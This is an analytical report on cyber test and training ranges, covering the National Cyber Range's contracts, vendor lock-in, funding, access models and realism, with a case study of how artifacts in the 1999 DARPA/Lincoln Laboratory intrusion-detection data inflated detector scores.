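When testing an AI agent, the cost of a run differs greatly from the cost of an event. Most of the expense of a range event probably comes from designing and checking the environment. If testers can then reset it automatically, each run after the first should cost little more than the computing it uses. If specialists had to prepare each run, many runs would be unaffordable at military prices. Even the five runs that AISI used for each model would cost $2.5 million if each were a separate event.

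Nextgov's article gives the $82.5 million from the Army's written justification, but also reports that officials had announced a $14 million, five-year contract in May. It doesn't reconcile the two figures. The larger one is almost certainly the five-year value. A $14 million contract would have provided $2.8 million a year to run a range whose smallest annual budget was $10 million. The range's budgets for fiscal 2014 to 2018 add up to $80.7 million, close to the larger figure, though the match may be partly a coincidence because those budgets also covered costs outside the contract. Defense Daily's report that training demand had nearly used up the operator's contract also fits the larger figure. The $14 million was probably the first instalment, although no public document confirms this.

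### Dependence on one supplier

The Army gave Lockheed Martin that contract without a competition. American law generally requires agencies to explain such a decision in writing, and the Army's explanation, signed in early 2013, shows how few options it had. ManTech, another defence contractor, had bid for the work in 2012 and lost. Army officials wrote that ManTech lacked the expertise to support the range, "nor do they, or the government, own the source code."

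Source code is the human-readable version of a program, which engineers need to repair or change it. The government had paid to develop the range, but the most valuable parts were the tools that built, checked and cleaned the networks. A new operator could have taken over the building and the servers. Without the source code, though, it couldn't have fixed a fault in the cleaning tool or adapted the software to new hardware. It would have had to write replacements and then persuade the Defense Intelligence Agency to trust them with secret data.

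The officials estimated that switching vendors would delay the project by 20 months. They also said it would duplicate costs, but the amount is redacted in the published version. The officials had to show that they had no alternative, so they may have overestimated the delay. But they did search government and commercial databases and consult other vendors before concluding that none could take over.

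DARPA paid for two prototypes so that it could choose between designs, but this early competition did little to give the Army a choice of operator later. APL's team had recent experience of building a cyber range. By 2013, however, Lockheed Martin had spent more than a year improving its own version and running it for customers, and the Army described the company as the only source with the recent knowledge that the work required.

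Four years later the Army tried to avoid repeating the problem. Its draft *Performance Work Statement (PWS) for National Cyber Range Complex (NCRC)* (2017) describes the work it wanted from future contractors. The new ranges would be in government-owned buildings, tentatively in Orlando, Charleston, Patuxent River, Fort Walton Beach and Aberdeen in Maryland. This alone would make it easier to replace an operator, since the winner of the next competition could start work in the same rooms.

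The draft also restricts what a contractor may install. Each contractor has to keep a plan for managing changes to the range, and one objective of the plan must be to use no proprietary or highly unique solutions. A contractor needs approval before installing an exception. A board chaired by the complex's chief engineer approves changes to the architecture, and the contractor has to document every change to an agreed design. When the Army asks how the range could support a new kind of mission, the answer should keep the range "hardware agnostic", meaning it doesn't depend on one manufacturer's machines.

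These rules would probably have helped, but the draft lists avoiding proprietary software only as an objective, and the board can make exceptions. The draft also doesn't settle who owns the source code of the existing tools or any new ones. Other parts of a government contract usually cover ownership, so the final contract may have settled it. If it didn't, a contractor could follow all the documentation rules and still leave its successor with software that nobody else may change.

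Under the contract that followed in 2021, the work has at least gone to several suppliers. Sweetspot attributes $59.9 million of the $91.1 million to Scientific Research Corporation, $21.5 million to Lockheed Martin and $8.8 million to The MIL Corporation. Most of the other contractors have received $30,000 each, probably the minimum that the Army guaranteed them. Most of the money therefore now goes to a company other than the original builder. But three companies still hold 99% of it, and Sweetspot doesn't show how many bidders competed for each order. An operator that has run a site for five years may have an advantage like the one Lockheed Martin had.

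### Does the range save $3 billion?

The Army's justification also says that ending the programme would cost the government "not less than $3B". The officials say the government saves that much by testing technology and training troops on the range before using new cyber tools. They also say that testing new cyber technologies takes 10 to 20 times longer without the range. Nextgov's account does not explain how the $3 billion was calculated or over what period it would be saved.

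If the period is the five years of the contract, the range would have to save about 36 times what the government paid Lockheed Martin to run it. At 30 events a year, that is $20 million per event.

The claimed speedup isn't enough to produce such savings. If it is real, and a test that takes 10 to 20 times as long also costs 10 to 20 times as much, the work in the $82.5 million contract would cost $825 million to $1.65 billion without the range. The saving would be about $0.7 billion to $1.6 billion, at best roughly half the claimed amount. Even this estimate is generous, because a team waiting months for equipment doesn't usually spend money as fast as a team running a test.

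The speed claim is doubtful for an ordinary event. Automation shortens the preparation, but a two-week attack still takes two weeks. For a four-week event to take 40 weeks without the range, preparation would have to take up nearly all of the additional 36 weeks. That may have been true of the largest and most secret tests on the older ranges, but it is hard to believe of a small test.

The rest of the savings would therefore have to come from flaws that the range helped to find before they became expensive to fix. This is quite possible. If a test reveals a weakness in a drone's design while engineers can still change it, the military may avoid modifying an entire fleet. A few such discoveries could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But someone would need to show which flaws the range found, what repairing them later would have cost, and whether another test would have found them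 anyway. The National Cyber Range was not the only option, since the 2015 exhibit refers to four military cyber ranges identified by Congress.

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have collected this information, or at least didn't report it as a measure of performance. In 2015 the Office of the Secretary of Defense listed the number of events, the rate of use and the number of weapons programmes supported. The 2017 list's measures for the original range were the increase in computing power, the number of events the range could support and the number of similar facilities. These all measure how much testing the range did or could do, rather than flaws found, repairs made or money saved.

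The Army also applied the number to the wrong decision. The $3 billion is the supposed cost of having no range at all, but officials were deciding whether to let another company run it, which would have meant a 20-month delay and some duplicated work. The range may well be worth its budget, and customers' willingness to fill it suggests that it is useful. But the $3 billion claim is too poorly supported to use in a case for building another testbed.

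### Upkeep

A range needs an owner with a budget, but the National Cyber Range had no regular funding for its first year under the Test Resource Management Center, which took it over in October 2012. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the money for fiscal 2013 came from DARPA, from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, from funds its research office reassigned from other purposes, and from the Center's own investment programmes. The range ran only eight events in the first eleven months of that year, although its staff were also busy with accreditation and improvements. Regular funding began in fiscal 2014, at $10 million.

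This gap is predictable because a research agency pays to prove that something works, and its interest ends about when the running costs begin. DARPA had asked Lockheed Martin to work out a business model in the beta phase, but the piecemeal funding suggests that nobody had secured a permanent source of money before the handover.

The managers turned to hardware next, and by early 2015 they planned to start replacing equipment and add capacity. In the last quarter of fiscal 2016 they paused events to replace computers and prepare for a security review. Afterward the range could run eight events at once, up from four, and create about 250,000 virtual nodes, up from about 50,000.

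Yet in May 2017, less than a year later, the Office of the Secretary of Defense asked for money to refurbish hardware "nearing end-of-life". The same budget exhibit mentions computers approaching the end of service, which usually means that the manufacturer will stop supplying repairs and security updates. This is consistent with the earlier account if managers replaced only some of the machines during the 2016 pause. Any machines left from the original prototype would have been about six years old. Equipment bought in stages wears out at different times, so a range's managers will probably always have some to replace.

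Secrecy makes replacement slower. Under the Army's 2017 draft, a contractor has to reassess changes to the range and get an official's approval before altering the approved hardware or software. The contractor also has to maintain an unclassified engineering testbed, where staff test updates and investigate faults before touching the secret range. A public testbed without classified data could avoid the security clearances and much of the approval process. It would still need a separate place to test updates, because a faulty update could change the results of every later test.

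Network content, such as stored machines, websites and attack tools, goes out of date faster than the computers that run it. In the copied office, someone has to notice when the firm changes its mail program, update the stored desktops, and check that the simulated staff can still use them. Someone also has to keep the red team's tools up to date and check that they still work.

Military testers had trouble with this from the start. In fiscal 2013 the Test Resource Management Center held a trial with an Army threat office and an Air Force test squadron. The underlying infrastructure was good enough to test a command system, but the red and blue environments and the tools for recording and displaying what happened needed significant improvement. Four years later, the Center was still planning a central library of reusable environments for its Regional Service Delivery Points.

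Updating content can also make older results harder to use. If a range replaces its copy of a mail server and this year's product does better than last year's, the customer can't tell whether the product improved or the network change made the difference. The range therefore has to keep the old version for comparisons as well as the new one for realism, which takes more storage and gives staff more combinations to check. The budget exhibits don't list this cost separately, perhaps because so much of it is staff time.

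Staff are probably the cost that automation reduces least. The Army's draft requires people with security clearances to operate each site, and others who can lead a table-top exercise and analyse the results. For each event, the government can ask for an initial report, a detailed plan, a quick summary of the results and a full final report. The final report includes any problems with the range itself, so that staff can fix them before the next customer arrives. Between events, staff also have to keep the accreditation current, apply security updates and investigate faults. If managers cut these staff in a quiet year, they would have to find new people and get them cleared before expanding again.

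## Who gets to use a range, and on what terms?

The National Cyber Range doesn't charge for range time. Christensen explained in 2015 that the Pentagon funded the range centrally, so customers paid only for their own staff and travel, the systems they brought and any special equipment. This suits a programme office with a tight budget, but when too many offices want the same month, the managers can't raise the price and have to choose among them in some other way.

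Governments subsidise other ranges too, so their operators have the same problem. The operators of the Pentagon's range approve and schedule each event. The Persistent Cyber Training Environment is open to a defined military workforce, and DETERLab and SPHERE are open to people who want to use them for research or teaching. Governments send teams to exercises at Estonia's CR14.

### A staffed service for approved customers

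In 2016 the National Cyber Range offered its services to the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and other government organisations, according to the Test Resource Management Center. A company would normally have gained access through a government customer, for example as the builder of a drone being tested. National Cyber Range (2017), a slide deck by the range's team, advertises an overview day in Orlando, and even that was limited to government employees and the outside engineers who advise them, all with at least a SECRET clearance.

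The clearance needed for an event depends on its contents, and even the highest clearance may not be enough. Eglin Air Force Base's *Test Resource Management Center National Cyber Range Complex Eglin Site* describes separate rooms for special access programmes, which are projects the government restricts to approved individuals. Someone with a Top Secret clearance but no approval for the project cannot enter.

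Because events are added to the schedule only at a monthly review, an office that just misses a review may wait weeks for a date. Building the network normally took only about a week, so planning and waiting for a slot probably take up most of the time before a test.

Customers can bring almost anything to the range, which allows unrestricted use of malicious software. Its staff can add programs that its library lacks. The range also has a Faraday cage for wireless equipment, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, so a tester can attack a phone inside without the signals reaching phones outside. Christensen said the cage worked for tablets and phones even in Top Secret tests.

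Offices are probably more willing to expose a weak system to a serious attack because the customer controls the data and can keep an embarrassing result private.

### Training on demand

The Persistent Cyber Training Environment serves people who need regular practice rather than one carefully planned test. Its main users are the teams of the Cyber Mission Force, which carry out U.S. Cyber Command's operations. The force had 133 teams in April 2022, with 14 more planned.

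HigherGov's *Cyber Training Environment (CTE)*, a summary of the budget documents for fiscal 2026, describes a platform where individuals can take courses tied to the qualifications for a particular job, teams can practise on an emulated network, and larger forces can rehearse real missions. Users can access the platform on demand, and it runs on regional and central computers as well as in the cloud. Its managers also use commercial data centres to reduce delays for users far from the main ones.

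Cyber Command funds the platform, so users don't pay for each session. They need clearances because the infrastructure includes a TOP SECRET enclave (a separately protected part of a network) and another marked SECRET/RELEASABLE. "Releasable" means the United States may share the enclave's contents with specified foreign governments.

The platform is "self-service" more for using content than for preparing it. A trainee can presumably start a stored course at once, but someone has to build a new network before a team can rehearse on it. The automation planned for fiscal 2026 should shorten that work. The managers also use commercial courses and outside vendors for individual training. New material therefore seems to come mainly through the platform's managers and suppliers, whereas a customer of the National Cyber Range can connect its own console.

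### An open research testbed

DETERLab gave researchers much more freedom but much less help. USC Viterbi's *ISI to Help Build DARPA National Cyber Range* (2009) calls the DETER testbed "a public facility for medium-scale repeatable experiments in computer security". The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for it. Academic users paid nothing and needed no security clearance.

To get public access, a professor or research leader applied to the operators for a project. If they approved it, the leader could admit students and colleagues. This made one identifiable person responsible for each group without requiring a government background check.

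The testbed ran on Emulab, software from the University of Utah. A researcher wrote a file describing the computers and the connections between them. Emulab found free machines, installed the chosen operating systems and configured the network to match the file. The researcher had full control of those machines and could install new software, including untested defences. A small network of standard machines was usually ready in minutes, though writing and debugging the experiment could take weeks.

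Suppose a student wants to test a defence against a denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a target with traffic. She requests fifteen machines to send the attack traffic, one to run a website and four to act as ordinary visitors. She runs the attack with the defence off, then again with it on. Another group can later check her result by rebuilding the network from her software and the file that describes her setup. But she has to plan the test herself, and if the four simulated visitors behave unrealistically, she may not find out until a reviewer points it out.

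DETER's operators extended Emulab to monitor experiments, manage risky ones and combine machines from several testbeds. Researchers used DETER to study worms, viruses, flooding attacks and attacks on the systems that route Internet traffic.

SPHERE, DETERLab's successor, is also funded by the NSF and open for research use. It puts more emphasis on reproducibility, so that other researchers can rerun published work. Researchers keep their results and normally want to publish them, which makes openness easier to sustain than in a military test, where the customer may have little to gain from publication.

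### A range shared by allies

CR14 hosts the technical environment for Locked Shields, an exercise that the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn has organised almost every year since 2010. Blue teams, each from one country or several, defend the systems of a fictional state against a red team. Teams can connect from their home countries, so they don't have to send all their members to Estonia.

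A country joins an exercise with a fixed date and a common scenario, which the organisers spend months preparing, rather than booking a slot and designing its own test. The fixed scenario limits what each country can learn about its own systems but makes comparison fairer, because all the teams defend similar networks against similar attacks. Participating governments cover the costs of their own teams. The public learns which teams did best, but a government has good reason not to disclose the attacks its defenders missed.

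Sharing a range also limits what it can contain. If one country contributes a secret attack tool, every participant who sees it used may learn how it works. Organisers therefore have to choose material that all the participating governments are willing to share. HigherGov reports that the National Cyber Range Complex supports exercises with one or several foreign partners, so the American ranges face this constraint too.

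| | National Cyber Range Complex | Persistent Cyber Training Environment | DETERLab and SPHERE | CR14, for Locked Shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Mainly defence and other government organisations | Mainly Cyber Command's teams | Researchers, teachers and students with an approved project | Teams from NATO countries and partners |
| Who pays | The Pentagon pays for the range, customers for their own staff and equipment | Cyber Command, with some Army funding | NSF | Estonia and the organisers, with governments paying for their teams |
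| Clearance | Depends on the event, up to Top Secret and special access | SECRET or TOP SECRET, depending on the enclave | None | Set by the organisers |
| How users get time | Planning meetings and a monthly review | On demand, or through a planned exercise | Online request for free machines | Fixed exercise date |
| Preparation | About a week to build, after planning | Little for a stored course, more for a new network | Minutes for a small standard network, plus the user's own work | Months, mostly by the organisers |
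| What users bring | Software, malware and physical equipment | Mostly themselves, since managers supply the content | Their own software and experiment designs | Mostly their defenders |
| Who controls the results | The customer | Presumably the military | The researchers | The organisers and national teams |

### Machines, content and people

The most direct official warning about capacity came from the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office independently checks whether military systems work under realistic conditions. *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of DOT&E's fiscal 2016 report, found that existing ranges would not be able to fully support expected near-term needs. The Cyber Mission Force needed training, military commands wanted more realistic exercises, and weapons programmes needed more tests, partly because Congress had just required cybersecurity assessments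 of all major defence programmes.

The National Cyber Range was already working beyond its original capacity in 2016 when it paused from about 15 August to 31 October for new equipment and a security review. It had only one site, so every customer had to wait or go elsewhere for those eleven weeks. It didn't receive its new authorisation to operate until February 2017. Today's complex has several sites, so an urgent test can move to another one if it doesn't depend on local equipment.

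The newer sites also add capacity. The Navy expected its range at Patuxent River to shorten testing, according to Southern Maryland News Net. DVIDS's *New cyber facility officially opens*, a military news release, describes the Eglin site as fully operational and working alongside the Air Force's 96th Cyberspace Test Group.

Adding computers to a range doesn't increase the supply of red teams, the people who play the attackers. In 2016 DOT&E said that demand for military red teams had more than doubled over about seven years, while many of the best operators had left for private companies with higher pay and a more relaxed workplace. Requests for red teams increasingly went unmet. If each of the National Cyber Range's 58 events in fiscal 2016 had needed a red team for two weeks, they would have taken 116 team-weeks, more than two teams could supply in a year even with no leave, training or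 preparation. Many events probably needed less, but the range was only one of the places that needed red teams.

Longer tests would make the shortage worse, but there is a good argument for them. DOT&E used a Persistent Cyber Opposing Force, a red team that stays active for long periods rather than only during a short exercise, on live military networks. The team found serious weaknesses that more than a decade of shorter events had missed. DOT&E considered this approach more realistic and a more efficient use of scarce red teams. On a range, however, a long test also occupies machines. A manager judged by the number of events per year would have reason to prefer several short tests, even if one long test would find more.

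In DOT&E's fiscal 2025 assessment, *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the chapter on what testers need, calls for ranges that can generate harmless and malicious traffic, along with realistic scenarios. It also calls for more investment in networks that represent likely targets, in stand-ins for enemy systems and in the emulation of opposing forces. The chapter makes no overall judgement about the number or size of cyber ranges, and the assessment doesn't repeat the 2016 verdict or say that the shortage is over.

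Staffing is also still a problem. DOT&E wants more trained testers and fully staffed red teams, with added expertise in cloud systems, unusual network protocols and AI-based attack and defence. It also planned to study how recent cuts to the Pentagon's testing workforce had affected its expertise.

The expansion may have eased the shortage of machines since 2016, but DOT&E gives no measurements of this. The National Cyber Range's managers had learned by 2016 that most customers wanted specialists to run tests for them, which fits the remaining gaps. A new site can host more events only if someone supplies its content, attackers and analysts.

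### When each service keeps its own arrangements

In 2016 DOT&E also warned that new investment would achieve less than it could because no single official was responsible for all the military's cyber ranges. It recommended appointing one with authority over their funding and staff, who would also identify and certify commercial ranges that the military could use.

The Pentagon adopted at least part of this arrangement. The Test Resource Management Center's organisation chart of December 2016 includes a deputy executive agent for cyber test ranges. Judging by the title, that official's authority did not cover training ranges. Separating test ranges from training ranges is awkward because a network built to test a defence can often also be used to train the people who will operate that defence.

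The Persistent Cyber Training Environment is meant to overcome such divisions by giving the services a common training platform. It is part of the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a set of systems that also includes tools for analysing data, commanding cyber forces and carrying out operations. The military wants these systems to work together so that a team can rehearse with the same kinds of data and commands it will use on a real mission.

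DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* reports that nobody ran an operational test of the whole architecture in fiscal 2024 or 2025. The training platform did get regular operational tests and tests of its resilience to attack, but those tests don't show whether an exercise on the platform will work properly with the separate command system. DOT&E said it had too little data for even a preliminary judgement of the whole architecture's effectiveness.

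Each military service buys parts of the architecture through many contracts and contractors, and these parts change on different schedules. The services' test agencies can't keep up with the frequent software updates. These arrangements make joint testing harder, though DOT&E doesn't show that separate contracts alone caused the gap. The architecture's unfinished requirements are another likely cause, because testers need to know what the combined system is supposed to do.

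Cyber Command has taken some steps to fix this. It was setting up a central programme office and had chosen a lead agency for operational testing, and DOT&E approved a test strategy late in fiscal 2025. DOT&E had already recommended in its two previous annual reports that the requirements be finished and regular tests begin.

Training courses are a clearer example of the services duplicating work. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, found that every military service it examined had its own course for cyber defence analysts. In 2015 a Senate committee urged the Pentagon to adopt joint training and discouraged the services from building separate programmes. The Pentagon initially complied and put the Army in charge of the common curriculum for this course and another for operations planners. The services later developed courses that potentially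 duplicated each other anyway, partly because nobody in the Office of the Secretary of Defense was checking whether they followed the joint model.

The services had understandable reasons for running separate courses. Cyber Command sets common standards, but each service has to train its people and serve its own objectives. The Air Force told GAO that the joint standards didn't fully meet the needs of the cyber forces it keeps under its own control, so a separate course may cover something useful that the common one lacks. GAO called the overlap "potential" and did not estimate how much money consolidation would save. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to find out which courses it could combine.

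The Pentagon had no readily available way to list the organisations involved in cyber operations, so after sending questions to 134 of them, GAO had to identify another 360. Its final count was 434 organisations conducting cyber operations and 70 supporting them.

GAO's findings concern courses and organisations rather than ranges, but the same duplication could easily happen on a shared range. Four services can log in to one platform and still maintain four versions of a course on it. They would save on servers but pay four teams to update nearly the same material. Common content needs someone with the authority to maintain it, and it has to be good enough that each service would rather use it than write its own.

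### What secrecy protects and what it costs

A military customer has good reasons to keep a test secret. An enemy could use a report on the drone's ground station to break into it. Testing an attack tool on a live network can also reveal the tool to anyone watching that network, which the National Cyber Range's managers gave as one reason to use a range. Christensen noted that cyber weapons are often more highly classified than the rest of a training exercise. A range with separate security levels lets operators practise with such a weapon without giving everyone in the exercise access to it.

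DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2024 says that working at several classification levels makes military tests more expensive and complex. Secrecy also limits who can run a test, since a skilled attacker without a clearance can't join the red team.

The greater harm may be that customers learn less from one another's tests. If twenty customers test similar firewalls and each keeps its data private, the twenty-first may repeat a test whose answer the range's staff already know but can't share. The results that customers do release may also be unrepresentative, because they have more reason to publicise successes than failures. Outsiders who read that a product passed a secret test can't check whether the attackers were competent or the network was realistic.

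Open testbeds allow that kind of check. If the student with twenty machines publishes her design, a critic can give the attackers more machines and see whether the defence still works. Open methods can also benefit closed ranges. In 2009 DETER's team brought its experience of running a public testbed to DARPA's new range, joining the engineering company SPARTA in an $8.6 million award. DARPA didn't choose SPARTA to build a prototype, but DETER's staff had been free to share what they knew. Staff at a secret range would find it much harder to share their experience with a university.

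Publication can also help an attacker, possibly before the owner of a weak system can repair it. This is a reason to delay publication more than to keep the test secret permanently. DOT&E recommends that testers find a weakness, help the owner fix it and then verify the fix. Publishing the test would often be much safer after the fix is verified, but not if other systems still have the same weakness or the attack tool itself has to stay secret.

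Independent criticism is possible even when test details are secret. DOT&E put the details of its 2016 findings in a classified report and published a summary that was quite critical of the military. Readers can learn that most operational tests found significant vulnerabilities without learning how to exploit them. But they have to trust DOT&E's account of the evidence, and they can't repeat the tests.

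The National Cyber Range Complex now also offers an unclassified workspace, which, according to the complex's Wikipedia article, makes access easier for contractors that don't usually work for the military. Wikipedia is a weak source for this, but HigherGov's summary of the budget documents also mentions unclassified capabilities and links them to workforce training.

A small software company could benefit considerably from an unclassified network, where its engineers could test a product or train before the company goes through the security clearance process. A company can't get a clearance just by applying, because a government office or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. If the engineers found a flaw during a test, they could also share the details with colleagues who have no clearance.

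The complex had already admitted some less typical users. *National Cyber Range Complex Charleston and NIWC Atlantic Fosters Collaboration* (Patterson, 2020) describes a hacking competition at the Charleston site that included students from the Citadel, a military college in South Carolina. Lockheed Martin's *Cyber Training Making its Mark in a New Southern Market* says the site would also serve industry, universities and international partners. Lockheed Martin helps run the site, so its description is better evidence of the site's intended use than of how often outsiders get in.

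An unclassified workspace removes one barrier, but it doesn't turn the complex into a public laboratory like SPHERE. The military still owns the complex and can give its own events priority. If customers there own their data, as they do elsewhere on the range, they can refuse to publish it. Staff also can't copy secret networks or attack tools into the workspace, so users may have to test against less realistic threats.

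## How realistic are cyber ranges?

A copied network can be accurate in one respect and badly wrong in another. For example, a copy of a firm's office network may run the same mail program as the original, while its thirty simulated employees all arrive at nine o'clock and never mistype a password. A single realism rating would hide these differences, so it is more useful to check seven parts separately: machines and software, network layout, background traffic, simulated users, accumulated files and history, defenders, and attackers.

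### The parts of fidelity

Operators usually copy a firm's machines by installing the real operating systems and programs on virtual machines, and they can check the result against the firm's inventory. The copies tend to be too uniform because every desktop is built from the same stored configuration, whereas a real office might have one machine that nobody has updated for a year and another with a program its user installed. A copy that lacks the administrators' tools can also make defenders look better than they are. In fiscal 2017 DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, found that defenders detected red teams much more often when the teams had to bring their own tools than when they could use those already on the network.

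Few ranges can reproduce a large organisation's network layout machine for machine, so operators shrink it. The resulting network is usually too small and too flat, with few internal barriers and few places to hide. The copied office has only thirty-four machines for an intruder to search and for defenders to watch. The small size probably helps the defenders more. The successful defences that DOT&E saw by 2017 were in small networks, which typically had at least one defender for every few hundred accounts. Red teams found it easy to move undetected across the Air Force's network, which had about 800,000 users. A range that shrinks the network but keeps a full-sized blue team will make the real network look easier to defend than it is.

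Background traffic in a cyber range comes from a generator or from a recording of a real network. Generated traffic is often too regular. Recorded traffic has the irregularities of real use, but it doesn't change when an attack takes down the mail server, and it may contain private messages. A tester can check either kind by comparing its statistics with those of the real network it stands in for.

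Simulated users are more realistic than a traffic generator. With GHOSTS, free software from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the operator installs a small program on each desktop and gives it a timeline. At the set times, the program opens the real browser, mail program or word processor and uses it. Because a real browser makes the web requests, the packets should look right, and the activity also leaves ordinary traces in the machine's logs. But the activity has no purpose behind it. A simulated payroll clerk may open spreadsheets and send email all day without preparing a payroll, and won't telephone a colleague to ask whether an odd invoice is genuine. A tester can check how realistic the simulated users are by showing people a day of simulated activity and a day of real activity and asking them which is which.

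Range designers can easily overlook the files and history that build up on a real network. A real office has years of messages, former employees' accounts, and perhaps a spreadsheet of passwords that someone forgot to delete. Intruders look for these things, but a range that wipes its machines after each event starts the next one with empty mailboxes. Operators can load the network with documents written for the purpose, or run the simulated users for some weeks before the event. Copying a real firm's files would solve the problem but expose its staff's private data to everyone on the range.

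A cyber range may have a live blue team, automatic responses or no defenders. A live team usually knows that an attack is coming that week, so it watches more closely than an administrator would in an ordinary month. If nobody defends, the attackers can take their time and undo their mistakes. Testers can measure how realistic the defence is by comparing how long defenders take to notice an intruder on the range with how long they took in past incidents.

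The attacker in a cyber range can be a skilled red team, a script or a collection of published attack programs. It is often weaker than the real threat, or more rushed. A script stops at the first obstacle its author didn't foresee, which can make a defence look stronger than it is.

### What Lincoln Laboratory built

The best-documented failure of realism concerns background traffic. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion-detection systems for DARPA. These systems monitor a network or computer and raise an alarm at signs of an attack. Researchers had no good common test for them because recordings of real networks contained passwords and private email that nobody could publish. The laboratory therefore built an artificial network, attacked it, and released recordings of the traffic.

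The builders of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation took great care to make its traffic realistic. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) explains that the builders based the mix of services and the hourly traffic on measurements from a real Air Force base. They took email from public mailing lists or generated it by computer so that word pairs appeared about as often as in English. They also inserted errors on purpose. Another version of the report adds that software on a few computers simulated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers using thousands of machines and websites, and that people generated some traffic by hand because it was too complex to synthesise.

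Four of the machines were real. They ran SunOS, Solaris, Linux and Windows NT and were the targets of the attacks. The laboratory's own paper, *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, describes the background traffic as similar to that of a government site with hundreds of users.

The 1999 recordings covered five weeks. Two weeks contained no attacks, so that developers could train their systems on normal traffic. Another week contained 43 labelled attacks for practice. Developers later received the last two weeks, with 201 attacks of 58 types, and had to identify the time and target of each attack. An alarm counted as a detection if it identified the right machine and came within 60 seconds of the attack. The laboratory compared systems at a setting that allowed no more than 100 false alarms, or ten a day. Eight organisations entered 18 systems, and the best four detected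 between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to find.

In 2000, John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon published a long critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*. He called the evaluation the only large-scale attempt of its kind that he knew of, but objected that the laboratory had not shown that its artificial traffic resembled real traffic. The laboratory said the traffic was similar to several months of samples from Air Force bases, but gave no supporting statistics except word counts for the email. It also had not shown how many false alarms the artificial traffic would cause compared with real traffic. This mattered because developers would tune their systems to the recordings, and a system could then do well on them and badly elsewhere.

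McHugh also noted that the developers ran their own systems on the data, which may have introduced more biases. The laboratory claimed that the research systems were better than typical commercial products, but it had compared them with a simple stand-in rather than an actual product. McHugh suggested running one or more commercial systems on the data before releasing it, partly to find faults in it.

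His critique raised doubts about the traffic but didn't prove that it was unrealistic. He worked from the published record, and the laboratory might have had better evidence in its files. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan of the Florida Institute of Technology later found the proof by accident while building their own detector.

### How a useless detector scored well

*PHAD* (Mahoney and Chan, 2001) describes a detector that learns which values normally appear in 33 packet header fields and raises an alarm when unusual ones appear. It found 67 of the 201 attacks at ten false alarms a day. But 33 of its detections came from the time-to-live field, which has little to do with attacks.

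Time-to-live is a counter from 0 to 255 that stops lost packets from circulating forever. The sending computer sets it, often to 64, 128 or 255, and each router on the way subtracts one. A packet that crosses two routers therefore arrives with 253 if it started at 255, or 126 if it started at 128.

In more than 12 million packets of attack-free training traffic, the counter took only ten values: 2, 32, 60, 62, 63, 64, 127, 128, 254 and 255. Many of the attack packets had 253 or 126 instead. The attacks had nothing else in common. Some guessed passwords, some flooded a mail server and some exploited a bug in Windows NT. Mahoney and Chan suggest that someone launched them from a real computer two routers away from the recording point, while the machines that produced the normal traffic were at most one router away. The 62 in the normal traffic doesn't quite fit this, since it could be a 64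 that had crossed two routers, but the way the test network was wired is still a much more likely cause than a property of the attacks.

So anyone could have scored well with a rule that raised an alarm whenever the time-to-live value was 253 or 126. The rule would be worthless on a real network, where the values vary because visitors are at many different distances. Mahoney and Chan counted 80 different values in a million packets from their department's web server. When they removed the field from their detector, it found 48 attacks instead of 67.

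In 2003 they tested how well a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work" could do by relying on such accidents. It checks one byte of the first packet of each incoming connection and has no information about attacks. During training it records which of the 256 possible values occur. Afterwards it raises an alarm whenever a new value appears, unless another new one has appeared in the past minute. They chose promising bytes using only the early weeks of data, as an entrant in 1999 could have done, and then ran the detector on the final two weeks. To see how it would perform on a real network, they repeated the test after mixing in an equal number of hours of traffic from the university server.

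| Byte the detector examined | Simulated traffic: attacks found, of 177 | False alarms | Mixed with real traffic: attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender's address, fourth byte | 71 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Time-to-live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |

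The best version found 45% of the attacks with well under 100 false alarms, which would have put it among the leading entries of 1999. The comparison is slightly inexact, because Mahoney and Chan did their own scoring and the official percentages counted only the attacks each system was meant to find. Even so, a detector like this should have done much worse than those entries.

The detector did well because the simulated network had so few visitors. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections during the two attack-free weeks, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, so any new address after that probably belonged to an attacker. The real server had 24,924 visiting addresses, more than half of which appeared only in the second half of the recording. A new address there usually belonged to someone reading a web page. Once the real visitors were added to the training data,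 every value of the address's third byte had presumably become familiar, so the detector had nothing left to flag. The four attacks that the first byte still revealed were legitimate detections, because the attacker had forged addresses from a range that nobody used.

The simulated traffic was also too clean. The real server received requests from 807 kinds of browser and other software, including some with misspelled or garbled headings, compared with five kinds in the simulation. Some of the difference arose because the real recordings were about three years newer. But when a simulator sends only correct packets, any faulty packet looks suspicious. For example, about 3% of the real mail connections skipped the usual opening greeting, while in the simulation only two types of attack did, so an attacker could have escaped detection by adding the greeting.

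Mahoney and Chan then ran five serious detectors, four of them their own, on both kinds of traffic. The number of attacks detected fell by 55% to 83%. Their best detector, NETAD, went from 128 to 41. By rules they admit were somewhat subjective, they judged that 48% of its original detections had a plausible cause, compared with 67% of those that remained. The ranking of the five detectors didn't change. An unrealistic test may therefore still show which system is better while greatly exaggerating how good they all are. But five detectors are too few to rely on this, and McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early speech recognition researcher, who found that switching to another set of test recordings did change which technique performed best.

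The evidence is limited because the real traffic came from one server and included at least a few dozen attempted attacks that the researchers hadn't removed, which could have lowered the number of detections. The researchers also think the logs from the four victim machines may be free of the problem, because real hardware and software produced them. The Lincoln network's flaws seem to have come much more from simulation than from emulation.

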